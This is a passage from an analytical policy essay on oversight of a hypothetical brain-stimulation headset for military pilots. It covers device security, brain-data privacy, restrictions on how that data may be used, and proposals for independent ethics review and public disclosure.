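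The seal makes tampering visible. If someone later changes the 93% to 97%, the codes for entry 19 and every later entry no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of them, so the headset should send its final code to an outside body after landing. The seal does not protect against readings that were already wrong when the headset recorded them, and no log can show how the current affected the pilot's judgement.

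### Security weaknesses

Security researchers have found several kinds of weakness in medical devices. Some wireless links do not check who is sending a command or do not encrypt data. Some devices accept updates without properly verifying their source. Attackers can also get in through equipment used with an implant, such as a clinician's tablet or a company's server.

Most of the evidence comes from heart devices. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin and colleagues showed in a laboratory that an outsider could read data from a defibrillator and change its settings. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack. The update required a clinic visit and carried a very small risk of making the pacemaker malfunction.

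Brain stimulators can have similar weaknesses. Flow's draft manual states that the headset's Bluetooth connection bypasses authentication and encryption. The FDA judged the company's cybersecurity documentation adequate, which is consistent with the manual if other parts of the system keep the risk low. A home user is also an unlikely target, but an air force should not accept a connection without authentication and encryption in a cockpit.

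*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, warned that BCIs could give adversaries new information about service members and new ways to influence them. Military medical researchers share the concern. Christopher Steele, whose Pentagon-backed consortium funds an implant to restore sight, told Marine Corps Times that they worry about an enemy hacking such a device in a combat zone. The implant uses AI to adjust the images its wearer perceives. Steele said its protections include isolated hardware, encryption and limits on the AI. James Giordano replied that a system that keeps learning might override its limits. That is another reason to put the most important limits in a separate circuit.

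Each weakness has a fairly standard remedy. The headset should accept commands only from equipment whose identity it can verify, encrypt its data in storage and in transit, and reject updates without a valid digital signature. Requiring physical proximity also helps. A clinician has to hold NeuroPace's wand within about an inch of the implant to program it, and the pilot's headset could similarly accept new settings only through a cable on the ground. Turning off the wireless link in flight would leave an attacker much less to target, but it would also prevent anyone on the ground from switching the headset off remotely, so it would be safer to start with two-seat aircraft.

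Interference can disrupt a device even when nobody is attacking it. NeuroPace warns that its implant can register signals from security gates in shops and airports as brain activity and may stimulate in response. Medtronic had to test whether interference could stop its implant from reading the brain correctly. Clinicians are not allowed to use that implant's adaptive mode in patients with two stimulators, because one could pick up the other's current. Aircraft carry many radios and sometimes a powerful radar, so engineers should test the headset with all of them switched on.

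### What brain recordings can reveal

A log detailed enough for investigators is also a detailed record of a pilot's brain activity. Neurable and the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose monitoring project does not involve stimulation, have tried to reassure people about such recordings. Neurable officials told Marine Corps Times that their system filters out EEG data its algorithms don't need and encrypts the rest in transit. Adam Molnar, Neurable's co-founder, added that a hacker who obtained someone's brain data "would not be able to make sense of it". William Aue, who heads the laboratory's cognitive neuroscience section, said the laboratory anonymises recordings during experiments and considers them hard to interpret without its algorithms.

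Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation replied that anonymity will not last. As AI improves, he expects people to extract more from leaked recordings and trace them to individuals. His colleague Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist, pointed out that in the laboratory, algorithms can already narrow down a person's identity using EEG from a medical cap. Both men campaign for laws on brain data, but Molnar partly agreed with them and said it was prudent to set up safeguards early.

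Filtering is the most convincing of the assurances, since nobody can steal data that the device never kept. Molnar's claim about hackers is much weaker, because researchers have published human EEG since 1929 and anyone with raw recordings can write new software to analyse them.

The research supports Genser and Pauzauskie up to a point. In *CEREBRE* (2016), Ruiz-Blondet, Jin and Laszlo recorded 50 people's brain responses to specially chosen images and identified every person correctly. A recording from a vibrating cockpit would be much noisier, and pilots would not be looking at the same images, so identification would probably be less accurate. But a squadron may have fewer than 50 pilots to tell apart, and anyone with the flight schedule might be able to identify the pilot from the time of the recording alone. An air force should therefore treat these recordings as personal data even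 after removing the names. UNIDIR's conference heard a similar warning about MRI brain scans, which researchers once thought they could anonymise effectively.

EEG can also reveal epilepsy, mild cognitive impairment and a range of emotions, according to Marine Corps Times. Epilepsy is the clearest case, since doctors routinely use EEG to help diagnose it. But an abnormal recording does not always mean illness. Gregory, Oates and Merry (1993), in *Electroencephalogram epileptiform abnormalities in candidates for aircrew training*, reviewed the EEGs of 13,658 healthy young men who wanted to fly for the Royal Air Force. They found discharges typical of epilepsy in 69 (0.5%), but few of those they could trace later developed the illness. At that rate, headsets worn by 1,000 pilots would detect such discharges in about five, most of whom might never have a seizure.

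The EEG signs of emotions and mild cognitive impairment are less distinctive, so a headset that labelled pilots anxious or impaired would often be wrong, and a wrong label could damage a pilot's career as much as a correct one.

### Keeping brain data out of promotion decisions

Pauzauskie worries that superiors could discriminate against soldiers whose brains do not respond to training as the system predicts. Molnar answers that Neurable's product is meant for informing its users, "not enforcing neurological conformity". He may well be sincere, but a company has little say in a customer's promotion decisions. Genser wants clear limits on what the military may use neural data for.

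Such limits have a practical justification as well as an ethical one, because pilots who expect the data to count against them will avoid the headset or wear it badly. In the survey described earlier, only one in three European airline pilots routinely reported it when they were too tired to fly, and pilots might be equally reluctant to use a device that reported on them automatically.

Military aviation already has a model for this separation. After a serious accident, the US armed forces usually hold a safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak in confidence and commanders may not use what they say for discipline. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence. The armed forces could handle headset recordings similarly, letting safety staff study patterns across many flights while denying access to promotion boards and disciplinary officers.

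Two exceptions are hard to avoid. The first is after a wrongful killing, when someone has to be able to open the log, or the pilot and the officers who approved the headset could escape responsibility. An investigator or judge outside the unit should decide whether to open it, and only for the flight in question. Opening the log would protect pilots too, since it might show that the headset malfunctioned.

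Fitness to fly is the other exception, because a flight surgeon cannot ignore signs of a seizure in a pilot who is still flying. But the headset's reading should lead only to a medical examination, and doctors should base any lasting decision on that examination. Even if the commander receives only the fit-or-unfit decision suggested earlier, people may guess why a pilot has been grounded for a month without explanation.

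To enforce rules on access, the system should record everyone who opens a pilot's data, and the pilot should be able to see that list. An air force could delete most EEG data after perhaps 90 days if no accident or injury has occurred. For the pilot's lifetime, it should keep a much smaller record of when the headset stimulated her, how strongly, and with which software. That record would reveal little about her mind, but she would need it if she fell ill 20 years later and wanted to show what the headset had done.

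## Proposals for independent review and public disclosure

A log protects the pilot only if someone outside her squadron has the authority to read it and act on it. Several expert bodies have proposed outside review of military neurotechnology. A defence minister has endorsed only one of these proposals, from France, and it probably does not cover the headset.

### What the French committee would allow

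In January 2020 the French armed forces ministry asked its Defence Ethics Committee, an 18-member advisory body, about soldiers with enhanced abilities. The committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) contains 17 guidelines. Under these guidelines, the armed forces should study an enhancement's effects on health before using it, including addiction and trouble returning to civilian life, and compare its benefit with that of other solutions. Each enhancement needs a written doctrine that sets out who is responsible for what. Military doctors should follow users over the long term and tell them about risks discovered later.

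Six of the guidelines are prohibitions, including bans on enhancements that affect a soldier's free will when firing, weaken control over the use of force, or endanger a return to civilian life. Another prohibits France from using enhancements whose side effects nobody has researched, even if the soldier consents. If that rule applied to the pilot's headset, France could not issue it today, because nobody has studied long-term use.

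But the opinion covers only enhancements that cross "the body barrier", such as drugs and implants. The committee treated neurofeedback, in which people watch their own brain activity and learn to change it, as a side issue because it is non-invasive and the soldier does it knowingly. The headset's electrodes stay outside the body but its current passes through the skull, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it crosses the barrier. The committee's point about the soldier's knowledge applies poorly to the headset, because a pilot may not know when the current is acting on her.

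The opinion makes consent the rule but lets commanders override it in situations that the ministry defines beforehand, though soldiers must still be told the risks. France requires consent for drugs that affect alertness. As evidence that this works, the committee notes that 37% of the air force pilots in France's 2011 Libya operation did not take slow-release caffeine, despite flying at night. But the committee also thinks soldiers who do the same job should generally receive the same enhancement, to keep units together, which would make refusal harder.

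Under one guiding principle, an enhancement should not become a reason to lengthen duty hours except in exceptional circumstances. This would help the pilot directly, because an air force could not normally issue the headset and then schedule longer flights.

In a speech published on the ministère des Armées website, the minister, Florence Parly, adopted some of the recommendations to guide the ministry's actions and said that invasive changes were not on its agenda. CNN (2020) reported that she also said the opinion "isn't set in stone". In April 2022 the Defence Ethics Committee gave the ministry an opinion on soldiers' digital environment. Its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) sets out nine principles and twelve guidelines for military AI.

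### Proposals with no government behind them

Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori, a public policy specialist, presented a more detailed procedure as a poster for UNIDIR's 2025 conference. Kori, in *Neuro Risk Impact Assessment (NRIA)*, borrows from the assessments that governments make before building a dam or a motorway. Reviewers would examine a military device at four stages: concept, design, testing and fielding. They would consider six subjects:

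- the operator's autonomy and well-being
- data protection and mental privacy
- safety, security and misuse
- humanitarian law and human rights
- reliability and meaningful human control
- effects on peace and development

For the headset, reviewers at the concept stage could ask why a nap would not be enough, and reviewers at the design stage could require a separate circuit to limit the current. In the poster, Kori proposes checklists, risk registers and "oversight triggers" but names nobody who could stop a project. A review without that power may not prevent harm. Under the main US law on environmental assessment, for example, an agency must study and disclose the damage a project would do, but may then go ahead. No armed force has publicly adopted the NRIA.

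The speakers whose views UNIDIR summarised in April 2026 wanted independent oversight of how companies test their own systems. They also suggested monitoring devices after release, as regulators do with medical devices, and requiring software updates and secure disposal in military contracts. States could voluntarily report research of military significance, though UNIDIR cannot require them to. Under a similar arrangement in the Biological Weapons Convention, only a little over half of members have filed their promised annual declarations in recent years.

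In a 2020 RAND study, Binnendijk and colleagues proposed an office to track and review BCI work across the US Defense Department, possibly in the Office of the Secretary of Defense or the Joint Staff. They worried mainly that separate teams would work in isolation. Its staff could notice that two services had found the same side effect, but they would prepare decisions for senior officials who may want the device. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has created the office.

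The engineers' association IEEE has done less. IEEE Brain's *Military and National Security Preamble* (2023) warns that rank could create ethical conflicts, but it also states that agencies are obligated to offer service members the most effective technology available, which is more a reason to use neurotechnology than a limit on it. The military part of the framework is unfinished. IEEE Brain's web page *Addressing the Ethical, Legal, Social, and Cultural Implications of Neurotechnology* lists a military working group, but only the medical part is open for public comment.

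Marcello Ienca of the University of Basel and his colleagues have called for a code of conduct for military research, according to Neuroscience News' *From Healthcare to Warfare*. Such a code could influence scientists who develop a headset, but not a commander who orders a pilot to wear it.

### Three ways the headset could slip through

The table shows how each proposal would deal with three possible failures: the government overrides the pilot's right to refuse, the current makes pilots bolder and nobody reports it, or the maker changes the fatigue detector after the review is over.

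| Proposal | Refusal overridden | Side effect unreported | Update not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Ethics Committee | Allowed in situations defined beforehand; pilot must know the risks | Doctors follow users over the long term | No specific rule; the ban on unresearched effects might apply |
| Kori | Reviewers consider autonomy, but nobody has a stated power to stop the waiver | No review stage after fielding | Covered only if an update triggers a new review |
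| UNIDIR | Non-binding human rights guidelines | Monitoring after release | Contracts plan for updates; nobody has to approve each one |
| Binnendijk and colleagues | Pilot could object through arbitration | Depends on a complaint | Central office might notice |
| IEEE Brain | Warning about pressure from superiors | General warning about safety | Nothing |

The French approach handles the side effect best because doctors would check for it on a schedule. If the pilot cannot tell what the device has changed, as Kamieński warns, a complaints office would probably receive no complaint.

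None of the proposals clearly prevents a software update from bypassing review. Reviewers could approve version 3.2 of the detector and never learn that the squadron now flies with version 3.3. Part of the remedy could be a headset that accepts an update only with two digital signatures, one from the maker and one from the reviewers. Nobody could then install a new version without the reviewers' knowledge. An advance agreement like the FDA's change plans would still let the maker fix urgent faults quickly.

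### Who appoints the reviewers, and can they say no?

The people who know most about military neurotechnology often work for the armed forces. One list of the French committee's members, on the ministère des Armées website, included a general who became head of the military medical service in October 2020 and a serving ministry director. Under the committee's guidelines, the medical service would help to run any enhancement programme, so its head was advising on his own service's future work. A 2025 ministry list includes academics and retired generals, who risk less by disagreeing with the ministry.

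The pool of experts is small in the United States too. James Giordano, who wants soldiers to be able to refuse without penalty, has served on a DARPA ethics panel and chaired IEEE Brain's neuroethics programme, according to his biography in Giordano and DiEuliis (2021). These roles do not weaken his proposals, and a board with no such members would struggle to understand the devices. But insiders should be a minority of the board. A legislature could appoint the other members for fixed terms, so that a minister could not remove them for unwelcome findings.

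All five proposals either leave the final decision with the armed forces or do not say who makes it. Advisers without a veto have less influence in a secret programme, because nobody finds out when their advice is ignored and so ignoring it causes no embarrassment. It would be better to require the reviewers' approval before pilots use the headset outside research. A minister could overrule the reviewers, but only in writing, for a limited period, and with a copy to the legislature. This would keep the final decision with an elected government and make it hard to overrule the reviewers without a deliberate choice.

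### What happened when overseers saw secret work

American law already lets some outsiders see highly classified programmes. The Pentagon must report each year to four congressional committees on its special access programmes, the most tightly held ones, and must normally notify the committees 30 days before starting a new one. For the most sensitive of these, the defence secretary can limit the information to the senior member of each party on each committee, eight people in all. These members have little time and few staff who could examine a brain-stimulation algorithm.

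Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, have a mixed record. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general examined MKUltra and objected to its secret LSD tests. The agency suspended them, although some senior officials wanted to continue. His access to the files helped him stop an abuse that outsiders could not have known about. But his review came ten years after the programme began, and the public did not learn of the programme until the 1970s.

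Congress has been slow as well. In 2009, seven years after the CIA started interrogating terrorism suspects, the Senate's intelligence committee began a full study of the interrogations. It published a summary in December 2014. The committee's staff reviewed millions of pages and found that the agency had repeatedly given misleading accounts of the interrogations. The staff had to work on a computer network that the CIA had set up, and the agency's own inspector general later found that CIA employees had improperly searched it.

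Both cases suggest that overseers with access to the records can find out what happened, but tend to do so late. A headset programme would need reviews on fixed dates, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. The reviewers should also keep their own copies of the logs.

An inspector general's independence has limits. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds but must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

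### Where a pilot could take a complaint

Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that each service might set up arbitration outside the chain of command, where service members and their commanders could object to harmful uses of a BCI. They compare it to the State Department's "dissent channel", through which diplomats can criticise policy without punishment. Officials must reply to a dissent message but need not act on it. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to urge strikes on the Syrian government, and the policy did not change. Requiring only a reply may be reasonable for foreign policy, but a pilot who reports that her BCI is affecting her judgement needs someone who can take it out of use that day.

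US law forbids reprisals against service members who contact a member of Congress or an inspector general. In a classified programme, however, a pilot who flies with a neural device could commit an offence by describing it to someone without clearance. Before her first flight, she should therefore receive the name of a person outside her command who has clearance to hear everything. She may also want to stay anonymous, which could become harder because Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an end to anonymous complaints to inspectors general in September 2025.

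Germany has a better model, in which parliament elects a commissioner for the armed forces. Any soldier can write to the commissioner without telling a superior. The commissioner can ask for files, visit units unannounced and report to parliament, but cannot give orders. To oversee the headset, a similar office would need a doctor on its staff and the power to suspend use while it investigates.

### What a secret programme could publish

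Governments already publish some figures about secret work. Each year, US intelligence agencies disclose their total budget and an estimate of how many foreigners they targeted under a major surveillance law. A headset programme could similarly publish how many people have used the device, how many serious adverse events have occurred, when the last independent review took place, and whether any minister has overruled the reviewers.

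The number of users matters as much as the number of injuries. Three seizures among 300 pilots would be a rate of 1%, which should probably end the programme, while three among 30,000 would be 0.01% and might be coincidence. A report of no seizures also means little without the number of users.

Publishing exact figures could help an enemy or identify a patient. If only 12 pilots wear the headset and the air force reports that one had a seizure, her colleagues may guess who she is. The air force could give the number of users as a range, such as 100 to 500, and combine several years of figures when the programme is small. It could keep the aircraft, the squadrons and the detector's error rates secret, since an enemy might use them to choose when to attack. Reviewers with clearance could still see the full figures.

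Published side-effect figures can also be hard to interpret, because a programme that looks for side effects will report more of them than one that does not. A low number may reflect poor monitoring, so the air force should also publish how many users had their scheduled medical checks.

### Would review slow everything down?

The Defence Ethics Committee held that research "must not be inhibited", because France might fall behind other countries. Delays from review could lead to deaths if a headset worked and tired pilots were crashing without it, but the evidence that scalp stimulation improves vigilance is currently too weak to support that argument. A rival also gains nothing by fielding an ineffective headset first. The government could still set deadlines for the reviewers, with temporary approval for a small group of volunteers if a deadline passes.

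A lack of review also causes some delays, such as the court-ordered halts to the US anthrax vaccinations. Deciding the headset's legal status early might take a few months but prevent years of delay.

A more practical objection is that a new review body could duplicate the work of ethics boards, flight surgeons and airworthiness engineers, who already examine parts of such a programme. This would waste time and might encourage each reviewer to rely on the others. The new body should accept their findings and concentrate on questions that nobody else has to answer: whether pilots receiving neurostimulation still hold fire when they should, whether an update has changed the device, and whether officials have called an experiment "equipment" to avoid asking for consent.

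### Does ethics review make enhancement respectable?

In *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, an article in Le Monde, Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021) object in principle to the French opinion and call for a debate in parliament and an international text rather than a ruling by a defence committee. They consider it unjustifiable to modify soldiers' human characteristics, and accuse the committee of treating other countries' choices as if France had no option but to follow. They argue that making a soldier less vulnerable and sensitive may improve his performance by diminishing what makes him human. They also argue that allowing commanders to impose such interventions would violate the Nuremberg Code's principle of consent.

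The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bernard Pêcheur* (2020) records that Pêcheur, president of the committee that issued the opinion, presented it to the defence committee in an open session of less than two hours. He appeared again in a series of hearings on military life that the Assemblée nationale held in 2025 and 2026. The 2020 session was a hearing on the opinion, not a vote on whether to allow enhancement.

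The critics are right that the power to override consent is the weakest part of the opinion. Their broader argument is harder to apply, because they do not explain where modification begins. Caffeine also changes a soldier's alertness, and French pilots may already take it in slow-release form.

Kori anticipates the charge of legitimising enhancement and replies that the NRIA is meant to protect human rights. That intention would not stop a ministry from advertising that a device had passed ethics review, even if the review could never have failed it. The US court that approves secret surveillance illustrates the risk, having rejected 11 of roughly 34,000 government requests between 1979 and 2012. The figure exaggerates the court's leniency, because the government often withdrew or changed weak requests first, but the judges heard only the government's side. Congress added outside advocates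 in 2015. A neurotechnology board could likewise appoint someone to argue against each device, and publish how many devices it had rejected or sent back.

### Uses that some experts want to ban

*Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques*, a joint opinion published on 7 April 2026 by France's national ethics committees for health (CCNE) and digital technology (CCNEN), recommends banning invasive neurotechnology outside medicine. Non-invasive stimulators would remain legal, but the law would treat all of them, including those that use ultrasound, as medical devices. The committees also want regular checks of error rates in devices that respond automatically to brain data, and research into what happens when people lose a device after long use.

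Their recommendations do not mention the armed forces. If the ban applied to soldiers, it would prohibit some implants that the defence committee did not rule out. One hypothetical example in the 2020 opinion is a closed-loop implant that releases an anti-stress drug, rather than a current, when stress gets too high. The defence committee did not recommend this implant, but its guidelines would not necessarily forbid it.

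A ban on implants in healthy soldiers would be relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a soldier has one. A ban on affecting a soldier's free will when firing would be much harder to enforce without an agreed measurement, such as the simulator tests of restraint described earlier. Koecke's proposed ban on weapons that fire before the soldier is aware of a decision would be between the two in difficulty, because engineers could inspect how the trigger works.

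Some ethicists, cited by Binnendijk and colleagues, would go further and consider even non-invasive brain stimulation inappropriate in military settings for now, because personnel have limited freedom to refuse and the long-term risks are unknown. Both reasons apply to the pilot's headset. They support a temporary ban on routine use rather than a permanent one, since long-term studies and a real right to refuse would address them. Controlled research with volunteers would have to continue during the ban to produce evidence that could justify lifting it.

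Parly replied that not everyone shares France's scruples. But healthy soldiers have so far gained little from brain stimulation, so a country that bans its routine use gives up little. Her objection would become serious if a device proved effective in battle, so a ban should come with a date for reconsidering it. The French civilian committees suggest reviewing their own recommendations about every five years.
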